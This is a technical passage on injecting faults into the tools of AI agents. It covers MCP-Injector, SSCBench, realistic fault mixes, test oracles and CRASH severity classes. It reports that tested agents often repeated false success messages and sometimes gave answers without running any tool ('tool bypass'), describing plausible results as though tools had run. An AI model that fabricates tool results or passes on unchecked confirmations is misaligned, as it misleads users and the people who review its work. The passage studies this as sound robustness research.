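Many payment services prevent double payments with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without paying again. This prevents a double payment when the harness automatically repeats a call with the old key. But if the model writes a new call and the harness gives it a new key, the service processes it as a new refund. A good test covers both cases. The experiments with MCP-Injector could only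 have covered the second, because none of the three frameworks automatically repeated failed tool calls.

He and colleagues injected the reverse fault in their airline example, a success message for a change that never happened. An agent that trusts this message leaves the change undone, whereas after a lost response it may repeat a change that already went through.

### Partial results

If an injector cuts a response in half, it may leave invalid JSON. The harness then reports an error, so the agent is again being tested on explicit errors. To test a silent fault, the injector has to remove some of the content but keep the response well-formed.

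Suppose a customer has five orders and asks for a refund on "the lamp". A lookup tool might normally return only the first two orders and a marker for the next page, which a competent agent then requests. If the marker is missing, the agent has no sign that there are more orders and may tell the customer that the shop never sold them a lamp. Deleting the marker along with the orders is therefore a much harder test than deleting the orders alone.

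In its `read()` example, LFI asks the real function for ten fewer bytes instead of cutting bytes off the result, so the program's next call continues at the right place. An agent injector can do the easier test in the same way, by lowering the page size in the request so that the server produces a real partial page. The marker for the next page is then correct, and an agent that follows it gets the remaining orders.

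The same approach applies to calls that change several records at once, such as a batch of three refunds in which one fails. The injector should forward two refunds and withhold the third. If it forwards all three and deletes one line from the response, it simulates a lost response rather than a failed refund, and an agent that sensibly retries the missing refund would pay that customer twice.

Iannillo and colleagues list truncated responses and partial results among the faults that their operators leave out, along with changes of schema.

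### Changes of schema

When a provider changes a tool's interface, the change usually affects requests, responses and the tool's description together, and it lasts. A simple injector may instead rename a field in one response and restore the old name in the next. This is unrealistic, and it may even make the task easier for an agent that notices the inconsistency.

Suppose the payment provider starts to count in cents and renames `amount` to `amount_minor`. A refund of 40 euros is now 4000. To imitate this faithfully without rewriting the tool, the injector has to translate in both directions for the rest of the run:

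- If the agent sends `amount: 40.00`, reject the call because the field no longer exists.
- If it sends `amount_minor: 4000`, convert the value to 40.00 euros and forward the call.
- If it sends `amount_minor: 40`, forward a refund of 0.40 euros.
- Convert every amount in the responses to cents, including those from the order lookup if it comes from the same provider.

In the third call, the agent uses the new field name but not the new unit, and the server accepts the call because 40 cents is a valid refund. An injector that only renames fields would not expose this mistake.

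The tester also has to decide whether the model sees the old or the new tool definitions. If the harness fetched the definitions before the update, the model still has the old schema and only an error message reveals the change, so the test measures recovery from a fault. If the harness fetches them again after the update, the new schema may contain everything the model needs, and the test mainly measures whether the agent reads the new definition and ignores the pattern of its own earlier calls. An injector that intercepts only tool calls, such as MCP-Injector, cannot change the definitions, so the second case needs an injector that also intercepts the request for the list of tools.

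## Choosing faults that resemble real ones

### Two reasons to inject a fault

A tester looking for weaknesses can use any fault that exposes one. If a 64-kilobyte order number crashes the refund server, the server has a bug, even if such numbers are rare. But a tester who wants to estimate how well an agent will perform in use, or to choose between two agents, needs what researchers call representative faults, which match real ones in kind and frequency.

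How often each fault occurs matters because agents handle some faults much better than others. Mazumder and Lia gave five agent configurations ten tests for each type of fault. On average, the agents passed 92% of the tests with execution faults, such as timeouts and server errors, but only 47.5% of those with bad data, such as stale or contradictory results. At these rates, the expected pass rate would be 83% (0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 47.5) if four in five real faults were execution faults, but 56% if four in five were bad data.

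The size of a fault matters too. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by language models with rule-based ones in the cloud platform OpenStack. It points out that a code change that stops a service from starting may reveal a real weakness, but a small defect tests something different because the service keeps running and its inconsistent data can spread.

### What a bug looks like from outside

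Agent testers usually imitate a broken tool by altering its response. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, examined whether such alterations resemble the effects of a bug inside a component. They put 2,957 faults, one at a time, into the source code of three widely used C libraries: a database, an XML parser and a compression library. The faults were of twelve types common in released software, such as a missing check or a missing initial value.

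For each fault, they ran the same program with the original library and with the faulty one. They compared the return values and everything the library wrote to memory that the program could reach. They used only the first library call whose results differed, because later differences might come from the program's reaction to the first one.

The fault had no visible effect in 61.8% of the runs. In the runs with corrupted data, the median damage was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library, and fewer than 40% of the faults stayed within one eight-byte memory word. Flipping a single bit or changing a single value therefore imitates a bug poorly.

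In 76 calls, the faulty library wrongly returned -1 or a null pointer, the usual signs of an error, and 71 of those calls also corrupted data. Among calls with any kind of wrong return value, 75.2% also corrupted data. An injector such as LFI doesn't reproduce this combination, because it returns an error code and leaves the program's memory intact.

A larger study partly contradicts that result. Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, put 10,287 faults into ten programs. Among the runs with corrupted data or an error signal:

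- 45.8% had corrupted data and no signal.
- 38.2% had a signal and no corrupted data.
- 16.0% had both.

Most error signals here did come alone. The two studies define signals slightly differently, since the later one also counts a forced end of the program. The first number is probably more important for agents, because it means nearly half of these bugs caused damage without any error signal.

The wrong values also followed patterns. Corrupted integers were mostly either special values such as 0 or numbers close to the correct one. Wrong pointers usually pointed to memory that was valid but belonged to something else.

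Agents' tools return text, so the byte counts don't apply, but the patterns suggest what a realistic silent fault might look like. If a bug makes the shop's order lookup read the wrong database row, the agent receives another customer's name, product and price, which are consistent with one another. An injector that replaces words independently is more likely to produce a lamp order with one absurd word, which an attentive agent can notice.

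A tester who has the tool's source code can put a fault in the code and let the tool produce the wrong response itself. Many such faults won't change the tool's response, so it is cheaper to run the faulty tool without the agent first and keep only the faults that do.

### Bit flips, chosen values and random values

Johansson, Suri and Murphy, in *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, compared three ways of corrupting parameters in calls between Windows CE and its device drivers. They flipped single bits, substituted values chosen by data type (much as Ballista does), and substituted random values. The table adds up their results for three drivers.

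| | Bit flips | Data-type values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 5,742 | 946 | 3,495 |
| Running time | 76 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Crashes or hangs of the whole system | 215 | 25 | 98 |
| Share of injections | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Vulnerable functions found, out of 18 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Driver ranked most vulnerable | storage card | serial port | serial port |

Bit flips exposed the largest number of vulnerable functions, partly because there were so many flips. Johansson and colleagues also suggest that a random number in place of a file handle usually fails the simplest check, while a number one bit away from the right one may pass. Random values exposed the one vulnerable function that bit flips missed.

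To find weaknesses, then, it pays to mix methods. By flipping only eleven of the 32 bits and adding ten random values per parameter, Johansson and colleagues could find all 18 functions with fewer than half the injections of the two full methods. (They chose the eleven bits after seeing the results, so another system may need different ones.)

The last row of the table is a problem for anyone with the second aim. A company that wants to know which driver to replace first gets a different answer from bit flips than from the other two methods. Johansson and colleagues didn't derive any of the three methods from a record of real driver bugs, so there is no obvious reason to prefer one answer over another.

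Bit flips were the best method here, but they were rare among the effects of code faults that Natella and colleagues traced. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Natella and colleagues counted an integer within 1,000 of the correct value as an offset. Flipping one of the lowest ten bits changes a number by at most 512, so many of the most productive flips would have counted as offsets, which were common. For a refund of 40 euros, a response of 41 is probably more realistic and harder to catch than a response of 2,147,483,648.

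### A fault mix from public bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues wanted to base the faults in MCP-Injector on reported incidents instead of their own guesses. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers and downloaded up to 200 recent issues (public bug reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each. They combined each issue or pull request with its comments into a thread. They then filtered out threads such as duplicates, build problems and those in other languages, which left 57,240.

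GPT-4o then assigned a type of failure and a persistence to every thread, at a cost of about 800 dollars. It found no failure in 42,411 of them. Without those and the threads it was uncertain about, 13,824 remained:

| Type of failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
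| Silent drop | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| All | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 100% |

The 18 combinations of type and persistence each get a weight, which is the probability that the injector picks that combination. For a permanent explicit error:

$$\frac{9{,}075}{13{,}824} \approx 0.656$$

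Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent ones 8.0% and transient ones 0.75%. Iannillo and colleagues put silent content faults at 19.1%, but that figure includes invalid outputs, which a schema check can catch. Excluding invalid outputs lowers the share to 15.1%.

To check the labels, two researchers independently classified 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence. These values seem to measure agreement between the two researchers, not the model's accuracy. The sample contained no more than five threads per combination, so only five came from the 9,075 permanent explicit errors. Even if the model had labelled all five correctly, its true error rate for that group could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

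### How realistic the mix is

Fault weights based on bug reports can misrepresent how often each kind of fault makes an agent's calls fail. Suppose a refund service has one bug that blocks 100 calls before somebody fixes it, and 30 brief outages that each make 20 calls fail. A user reports the bug, but nobody reports the outages because each ends before anyone can describe it. The bug tracker then contains only a permanent fault, although transient faults caused 600 of the 700 failed calls (86%).

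Anthropic's *Elevated errors for MCP calls* (2026) records a real outage of this kind on 26 March, which the company marked as resolved 16 minutes after its first notice. An agent working at the time could have run into several errors, but the maintainers of the MCP servers would have had nothing to fix.

Many permanent faults in bug reports also occur before an agent starts work. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), another classification of reported faults, places 88% of them in three categories about settings and configuration. A developer who connects a server with the wrong settings will often notice the mistake at once and fix it, so the fault never reaches the customers' agent.

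Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that issue reports favour persistent, reproducible faults, and they call their mix a "stress profile". They add that its shape agrees with a 2010 study by Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi of 520 software faults in NASA missions. In that study, 61.4% of the faults were Bohrbugs, which reappear whenever the same conditions recur. This is weak support, because the share is well below 91.3% and a study of software bugs doesn't cover overloaded servers or lost connections.

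Bug reports also rarely give the details an injector needs, such as how far off a wrong number was or how many calls an intermittent fault affected. Iannillo and colleagues therefore set the length of the delay, the share of altered words and the typical duration of an intermittent fault by hand, and used the data only to determine which type of fault the injector picks.

For explicit errors, Iannillo and colleagues designed the intermittent faults so that 6.9% of calls would be faulty. This figure is the share of reports that describe an intermittent fault, 669 / (669 + 9,075), which doesn't measure how often such a fault recurs once it has begun. A fault that affects every second call needs a value of 50%, however many people report it.

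The released injector doesn't reach even 6.9%. During an intermittent explicit error, each call has only a 2.2% chance of failing and the episode lasts about 4.3 calls, so more than nine in ten episodes produce no error. Intermittent faults have 8.0% of the weight but were only six of the 1,905 faults that fired. The other three non-permanent faults were transient, and their small number follows from the data, since 0.75% of 450 runs is about three.

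The agents' tendency to keep working with wrong outputs also changed the mix. Permanently incorrect outputs had 12.5% of the weight but made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. Anyone who wants a particular mix of faulty *calls* has to check the log afterwards.

Gupta chose fault types by hand and included several that a retry can fix, such as connection resets and soft rate limits. An agent that retries everything should do better on Gupta's benchmark than under MCP-Injector's mix of faults. Neither set of fault frequencies comes from counting failed calls.

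### What operational data show

Permanent faults are common among public MCP servers. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked remote servers from 1,869 repositories every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that only 76 of 179 registered addresses were reachable. Many of these servers may be abandoned hobby projects, though, and a business would be unlikely to connect its refund agent to one.

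Liu and colleagues also compared the first and latest versions of 515 servers. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. Changed interfaces evidently often cause problems, but MCP-Injector has no fault operator for them.

Logs of actual tool calls are scarcer. The most relevant source is *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal*, from Aident AI, a company that sells agents access to external tools. Over 13 days in August 2026, 910 of the 4,187 calls (21.7%) failed, and the daily success rate ranged from 52.2% to 94.5%. At least 131 of the failures needed a person to act, for instance by adding credit or connecting an account, so retrying would not have helped. But Aident AI labels 770 of the failures "Action error", which can cover anything from a network problem to a bad argument. The log also doesn't record how long faults lasted, and it counts a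 false report of success as a success.

It does help with one of the values that Iannillo and colleagues set by hand, the length of MCP-Injector's delay. Half of the successful calls finished within 2.5 seconds and 95% within 18.4 seconds, so the 30-second delay represents an unusually slow call.

A high failure rate may also be easy to reduce. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* describes a service that connects agents to data sources. At first, 27.6% of 1,579 calls in one week failed. The causes included rate limits at the data sources and agents choosing the wrong tool from several similar ones.

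Errors that the agent causes itself shouldn't go into an injector's fault mix, because they will occur anyway. They can be most of the errors in a log. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), agents built financial models by writing and running code, and 2,009 of their 23,186 calls returned an error. Only four were faults in the tools. In 1,350 cases the agent's own Python code failed, and in another 467 the call lacked a required argument, apparently because a limit on output length had cut it off. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking tasks, the error rate ranged from 2.3% with GPT-5.4 to 12% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a tester took the injection rate from Gemini 2.5 Pro's log, the injected faults would duplicate mistakes the agent already makes.

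The largest data set, in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, covers calls to models rather than tools. It draws on records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers. In February 2026, 5% of model calls failed, and exceeded rate limits caused 60% of those failures. In March, 2% failed, and rate limits caused about a third. Rate limits usually pass after a wait, so this is some evidence that far more than 0.75% of faults in use are short-lived. The change between the two months also shows how quickly a fault mix can go out of date. MCP's use has grown since Iannillo and colleagues collected their reports. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level.

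A developer could get better numbers from an agent's own logs. The logs would need to record the arguments of every failed call, the error, and when an identical call next succeeded. The arguments help to separate the agent's mistakes from the tool's, and the time shows how long the fault persisted. For calls that must not run twice, such as refunds, a harmless request to the same provider can show when the service is working again. Silent faults need a separate check, such as a nightly comparison of the refunds the tool confirmed with the payments that left the bank. Until such records exist, testers can publish a separate score for each type and persistence of fault, so developers can weight the scores by the faults in their own logs.

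## Deciding whether an agent handled a fault correctly

### An oracle without a specification

To check software automatically, a tester needs the component, a machine-readable specification of correct behaviour, and a way to compare the two. The specification is the difficult part, because off-the-shelf software often comes without one and writing it afterwards takes a lot of work. Kropp and colleagues used the specification "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which applies both to a function that opens files and to one that computes a cosine.

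The drawback is that a function passes as long as it returns something, so Ballista recorded Silent failures (a missing error code) and Hindering failures (a wrong error code) as passes. Kropp and colleagues wanted to detect these failures but saw no way to do so for hundreds of functions without detailed information about each one.

The 1997 benchmark covered only seven functions, so Koopman and colleagues could search the test log for calls that reported success but should have returned an error. The correct result was sometimes unclear. Reading one byte past the end of a buffer is an error, but the operating system may be unable to detect it because the hardware usually protects memory in whole pages. They therefore counted only accesses to the addresses 0 and -1 as Silent failures. They also excluded calls such as a write of length zero, where a function may reasonably ignore the other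 parameters. When a call had several bad parameters, they accepted any error code that fitted one of them.

### Comparing several systems

Koopman and DeVale tested up to 233 functions on 15 systems, too many to write down the right answer for every test, so they compared the systems with one another. If one system returns an error code for a call and another reports success for the same call with the same values, the second has probably missed an error. They used these comparisons to estimate that 6–19% of exceptional tests gave no sign of an error.

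The method would also work for two refund servers. If one rejects an amount of -1 and the other confirms it, testers have reason to inspect the second without having to write a rule about negative refunds.

But comparing systems misses an error when they all wrongly accept the same call, and independently written programs do sometimes fail on the same inputs. A difference between two systems isn't always an error either. Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, in *SibylFS*, point out that file systems differ in many details, both from one another and from the written POSIX standard. They wrote a formal specification of the range of behaviour a file system may show and used it as the oracle. This avoids both problems, but it requires writing a specification, which Ballista's testers did not need.

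Comparing agents with one another is less promising, because they can all accept the same false response. In one of the experiments described below, a tool gave the wrong date for a return flight. All 149 runs, across five model configurations, used that date, so a vote among the configurations would not have detected the error.

### Why an agent's oracle has to judge meaning

The oracle, which decides whether an agent passes a test, has to compare what the agent said and did with the payment records. Agents rarely crash, so a test that looks only for crashes and hangs would pass an agent that repeats a false refund confirmation to a customer. A test that checks only the payment records would fail that agent, because the customer hasn't been paid. But if the injector blocks every payment attempt, the records look the same whatever the agent does, so the test would also fail an agent that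 checks for the payment, finds none and hands the case to a colleague. To determine whether an agent ignored a warning, the oracle also needs a record of what information the agent had at the time.

### Adoption and counterevidence

He and colleagues built SSCBench around this last point. It has 120 test cases, 30 for each of four fault operators, set in the simulated shop and airline of τ-bench, an existing benchmark.

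| Fault | False information | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | the return flight is earlier than it really is | the outbound flight, in the same response |
| Payment source | the wrong category of payment | the payment identifier, in the same response |
| Item option | the wrong option for an ordered item | the product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered |
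| Write effect | "success" for a booking change that never happened | the unchanged reservation, if the agent reads it again |

An agent adopts the fault in a run if it treats the false information as fact at least once, in a message or a tool call. Looking something up to check a doubtful value doesn't count.

Counterevidence has to meet five conditions. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false response, and concern the same entity and the same state or request. The injector must not have altered it. Together with what the agent already knows about the task and the tools, it must be enough to contradict the false response. These conditions exclude much information that is only related. For example, a difference between the price on an order and today's catalogue price is not counterevidence, because no rule requires the two to agree.

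He and colleagues included a case only if they could show that a permitted series of tool calls would reveal the counterevidence before the agent used the affected fact. Without this check, a test might fail an agent for missing evidence it could not have found. They also tested each model configuration with faults only on tasks it had already solved without them.

Whether the evidence arrives in time depends on the agent, since the agent chooses which tools to call. With the suppressed booking change, three orders of events are possible:

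```text
false success -> reads old booking -> "flight changed"     before first use
false success -> "flight changed" -> reads old booking     only afterwards
false success -> "flight changed" -> end of run            never
```

The first use is the first message or call that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong. If an agent reads the old booking and then says "the change did not go through", that message is a first use. The same classification therefore works for agents that get the fact right despite the fault.

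### The suppressed booking change

The five configurations used two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. He and colleagues recorded 1,191 faulted runs, but their main analysis uses only the first run of each case, which gives 141 runs for the suppressed booking change. They report the adoptions by the time of the evidence, and the number of runs in each row is the sum of their results for each configuration.

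| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs that adopted the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All | 141 | 101 |

Agents adopted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 cases (72%), which supports the claim that they usually repeat or act on one. In 57 of those 101 cases they never saw contrary evidence, and in another 27 they saw it only after the mistake, so 72% is not the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence. Only the first row covers cases where agents already had that evidence, and there they adopted the false confirmation in 17 of 57 (30%).

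All 40 runs that resisted the fault are also in the first row. Every agent that had not yet seen the old booking believed the confirmation, because nothing had given it a reason to doubt it. Whether this counts as bad behaviour is debatable. A human clerk whose screen shows "Refunded 40.00 EUR" would normally tell the customer so. A shop may well want its agent to check the payment when the refund is large, but then the tester has to write that requirement into the oracle.

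The models differed mostly in whether they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false success in one. The larger DeepSeek model never read the booking and adopted the false success in all 30 of its runs. Because it never saw the contrary evidence, these runs don't show whether it can handle such evidence correctly.

A paired experiment changed how often agents checked. He and colleagues took four of the configurations and removed a cue that prompted the agent to read the reservation again. In 115 pairs of runs:

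| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation again | 61 | 18 |
| Agent saw the evidence before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the false success | 76 | 115 |

Since the cue was the deliberate difference within each pair, this is good evidence that the cue affects adoption. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because removing the cue may have changed the agents' behaviour in other ways. The result is a problem for testers, because two benchmarks that inject the same fault into the same model could report very different adoption rates if only one of them prompts the agent to look again.

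In a second paired experiment, with the two DeepSeek models, the researchers made the reservation record agree with the false confirmation. The agents then adopted the false confirmation in all 56 pairs, up from 47 when the record contradicted it. The agents that had resisted it were evidently reacting to the contradiction rather than distrusting success messages in general.

### Evidence that the agent has but doesn't use

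The return-date fault had the opposite pattern. All 149 runs adopted the false date, even though the outbound flight that contradicted it was in the same response and so was available before the date was first used. To detect the error, the model had to infer that a return flight can't come before the outbound flight. For the payment fault, where the evidence also came with the false value, 89 of 150 runs adopted the false value.

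The results for the item-option fault were in between. Excluding ten control cases, agents adopted the wrong option in 15 of the 25 runs where evidence appeared before first use and in 32 of the 33 runs where it appeared only afterwards. Under a stricter rule for including cases, the figures were 6 of 13 and 16 of 16.

Having the evidence in its context therefore does not guarantee that the model draws the conclusion. How easily it does so depends heavily on the fault, so an average over the four operators would mean very little. He and colleagues also call their comparisons between early and late evidence descriptive. An agent that checks a booking before speaking may be more careful in other respects, so the timing alone may not explain why it does better.

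### Preventing, correcting and repairing a mistake

An oracle that checks only the agent's last message would miss many of the runs in which the agent adopted the false claim. The agent had dropped the claim by the end in 26 of the 27 runs where it saw the unchanged booking too late. It kept the claim to the end in 14 of the 17 runs where it had made the claim despite having seen the booking.

The 17 runs do not show that late evidence works better. Agents in 40 other runs had already used the same kind of evidence to avoid the mistake, so the 17 contain the agents it had failed to convince. Late evidence was much less effective with the item-option fault, where 20 of 32 agents still endorsed the wrong option at the end.

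According to He and colleagues, prevention, later correction and repair should be kept separate. Suppose an order lookup wrongly shows that a customer has had no refund, so the agent sends 15 euros a second time. It then sees both payments and apologises. The agent failed to prevent the error but corrected what it said. The shop is still 15 euros short, and only the payment records can show whether anyone gets the money back. SSCBench records the agent's final position on the false claim, but it doesn't measure repair.

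The distinction also matters for messages, because a customer who reads "your refund is on its way" may close the chat before the correction arrives.

### Automatic oracles compared

Reading every run by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether programs could do it. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled every disagreement, even where two of the three had agreed. In 88 of these runs the agent had adopted the fault and in 32 it had not. The researchers then gave the runs to several automatic oracles:

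| Oracle | Adoptions found | Resisting agents wrongly flagged | First false use located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | 0% | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| Model judge | 56% | 15 of 22 | 34% |
| Model judge that also knows what contradicts the fault | 83% | 16 of 20 | 49% |
| AgentRx, adapted to use the same information | 82% | 16 of 30 | 51% |
| Mined invariants | 84% | 29 of 32 | 0% |

(The third column has smaller totals where an oracle gave no verdict on some runs.)

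The schema validator found nothing because the injected responses were well-formed. The mined invariants, which are rules the researchers extracted automatically from clean database states, detected the false data almost regardless of what the agent did with it. They flagged 29 of the 32 agents that had resisted the false data, and none of 40 clean runs. This makes them good at detecting faults, but a tester who injected the fault already knows it is there and needs to find out whether the agent handled it correctly.

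The model judges had a similar weakness. With the extra information, the judge wrongly flagged 16 of 20 resisting agents but only 5 of 32 clean runs. AgentRx, which diagnoses why an agent's run failed, wrongly flagged a somewhat smaller share of resisting agents, but still more than half.

The usual summary score hides how poor these results are. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really were adoptions, recall is the share of adoptions that the oracle found, and the F1 score combines the two. A useless oracle that flags every faulted run has a recall of 1 and a precision of 88/120 = 0.73, so:

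$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.73 \times 1}{0.73 + 1} \approx 0.85$$

None of the oracles that received all 120 runs scored above 0.82.

AgentRx's errors also depended on the evidence in the run. It detected 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence appeared before first use and 90% when it appeared afterwards, but only 9% when it never appeared. An oracle that has access only to the conversation may have trouble detecting a false claim that nothing in the conversation contradicts. For the suppressed booking change, counterevidence never appeared in 57 of the 101 adoptions, so a tester who relied on AgentRx would have counted far too few adoptions.

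The automatic labels behind the main results were better, matching the reviewers' labels for adoption in 111 of the 120 runs. The labeling procedure first lists every later reference to the affected fact, without knowing which value is false, and then decides whether the agent treated the false value as true. Splitting the task this way seems sensible, but the same team designed both the faults and the procedure, and other faults may be harder to label.

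### When the reference answer contains no answer

A judge also needs a reliable reference to compare the answer with. In the benchmark for injected arguments that Gurram used, the stored references were texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which described the task and contained no values beyond those in the user's request. A judge with only this text can't tell whether a reported temperature came from the tool, was for the wrong city or was made up.

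Gurram replaced these references with a validator that uses no language model. It works out from the request which calls the agent should have made, recomputes the simulated tools' correct results, and checks the tools called, the arguments they received, any changes to stored data, and the values in the final answer. While building it, Gurram also found that in 360 of 945 checkable tasks, the benchmark's list of correct calls contradicted the user's request, often because the task generator had drawn a random value twice instead of reusing the first one.

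The experiment's result depended on the choice of oracle. On the same 1,085 pairs of runs, injecting a wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points according to the validator. According to a majority vote of three model judges, the increase was 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. According to a simple word-matching test, the error rate fell by 3.2 points. That test could accept an answer that shared only one longer word with the reference, such as "Mumbai". It scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 63.4% on 306 runs, compared with 5.6% from the validator on the same runs.

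Researchers often validate a model judge by measuring its agreement with people. Here, Cohen's kappa between judge and annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of prompt and judge. But the annotators were also unreliable, because they had seen the same uninformative references. They agreed closely with one another but differed from the validator on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram checked those 18 against the recomputed tool results and found that the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of them, the agent had run no tool and had only described a plausible result.

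The validator requires tools whose correct results a program can recompute. This is possible for a test shop, where the tester controls the orders and payments, but not for a live weather service.

### Answers without tools

In Gurram's tests, agents reported tool results without running a tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These reports occurred largely because the harness accepted a final answer written in the same output as a tool call, without running the call. Such an agent can look immune to tool faults if the tester doesn't check the log for actual calls.

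Iannillo and colleagues found the same problem with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored several aspects of each run out of 10. It gave an agent that did every conversion in a unit-conversion task from memory 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for using tools appropriately. Unit conversions from memory may well be right, so the high task score isn't unreasonable. But an agent answering a question about a customer's order can only guess if it hasn't looked the order up.

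A completed run counted as "tool bypass" if it scored at least 4 for fulfilment but below 2 for appropriate tool use. Of the 450 runs with faults, 27 met this definition, as did 21 of the 450 runs with a null injection and 16 of the runs without the injector. Most of the bypassing therefore had little to do with the faults. Only the agents built with OpenAI's framework bypassed tools more often with faults, in nine runs instead of three, and chance could explain that difference.

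Bypassing the tools still distorts the comparison, because guessed answers keep their high scores when faults lower the scores of answers that depend on the tools. Runs that scored below 2 for tool use earned 5% of all fulfilment points with the null injection and 16% with faults. Iannillo and colleagues therefore also calculated a grounded score, which counts fulfilment only if the score for tool use is at least 2. With this score, the average loss from faults was 63% instead of 58%.

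### Runs that never met a fault

In 17 of the 27 tool-bypass runs in the fault condition, the agent made no tool call, so the injector had nothing to alter. These 17 are among the 55 runs (12.2%) that received no fault. An oracle that checks only the final score would count them as surviving a fault if they scored well. When Iannillo and colleagues left out all 55, the average loss in task completion rose from 60% to 67%.

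SSCBench checks separately whether the false information reached the agent, which it did in 1,189 of the 1,191 faulted runs. Delivery isn't always enough to judge how the agent handled the fault. In five of the 96 first runs with a wrong item option, the agent never used the affected fact afterwards. These runs show neither resistance nor adoption, and He and colleagues reported them separately.

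### Random variation in the agent and the judge

A model judge may give different scores to the same run. Iannillo and colleagues had theirs score each completed run five times, with the criteria in random order, and took the median. This reduces noise from the judge but not variation in the agent, because all five scores come from the same run.

Detecting an intermittent failure takes repeated runs, and rarer failures take more. If an agent mishandles a fault 20% of the time and the runs are independent, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that three runs all pass. The tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even if 30 runs all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is almost 10%.

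Repeating one case many times provides little evidence about other cases, however. The 30 item-option cases in SSCBench came from only 15 orders, and an agent that misreads one item in an order may misread the next for the same reason. He et al. therefore calculated many of their confidence intervals by resampling related runs as groups. For the smaller DeepSeek model, evidence about the wrong item option came before first use in 28% of 18 runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 57%.

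## Scoring the severity of failures

A failure rate counts all failures equally, but an agent that promises a refund that nobody sends may cost the customer more than one that ends the chat with an error message. The CRASH classes distinguish such failures, although how the classes rank in severity depends on what the system is for.

### How the 1997 benchmark assigned the classes

Koopman and colleagues used two sources of evidence. The watchdog on the second computer could tell which processes on the test machine still responded, and the log held the result of every call that returned. In outline:

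```text
the benchmark task stops responding
    the starter task has stopped too             ->  Catastrophic
    the system still lists the task as active    ->  Restart
    the task has ended                           ->  Abort

the call returns
    success, where an error was due              ->  Silent
    an error code that fits none of the inputs   ->  Hindering
```

A program could assign the first three classes without knowing what the tested function was for, but the last two required a judgement about the correct result. For example, an "invalid memory access" code is Hindering if the only bad parameter was the file handle.

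A Catastrophic failure is any failure that spreads beyond one task, but the detection method covered only some of these. The watchdog would have missed a call that damaged some third program but left the benchmark and the starter running. It is easy to leave the same gap when testing an agent, by checking only the order the customer asked about.

### Which class is worst

For a typical workstation, Koopman and colleagues ranked the CRASH classes by their impact on operation, in the order of the letters, from most to least severe. The definitions suggest why. A Catastrophic failure usually means resetting the whole machine, which stops everyone's work on it. After a Restart failure, somebody has to notice the hang and kill the task, whereas an aborted task has ended by itself. After a Silent or Hindering failure, the program is still running and the user may be able to carry on.

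They did not think this order held for everyone. A software developer may worry more about Silent failures, because each one is a missed chance to find a bug before release. In fault-tolerant systems, Restart, Silent and some Catastrophic failures may be the worst. Designers of such systems usually assume that a broken component fails fast, stopping at once and visibly so that a backup can take over. An abort fits this assumption, but a hang leaves the component broken for some time before anything detects it, and a Silent failure may leave nothing to detect.

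Koopman and colleagues reported a separate count for each class instead of a weighted sum, because users' needs differ so much. A single rate can also hide a severe failure, as it did with the LynxOS crash in the 1998 tests. They hoped that vendors would eliminate the most severe failures first, so that buyers could compare systems at the most severe class that still occurred. None of their five systems had a Catastrophic failure, so Restart was the useful class to compare at the time. An earlier version of one of the five, Mach, had 92 Catastrophic failures. They advised readers to take only large differences in the counts seriously.

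### The scale for web services

Laranjeiro adapted the five classes to services:

- Catastrophic: the software that provides the service becomes corrupted, or the server or its operating system crashes or reboots.
- Restart: the provider's software stops responding and somebody must terminate it by force.
- Abort: the service ends abnormally, for instance with an unexpected exception.
- Silent: the service reports no error, although it could not complete the operation or completed it abnormally.
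- Hindering: the service returns the wrong error code.

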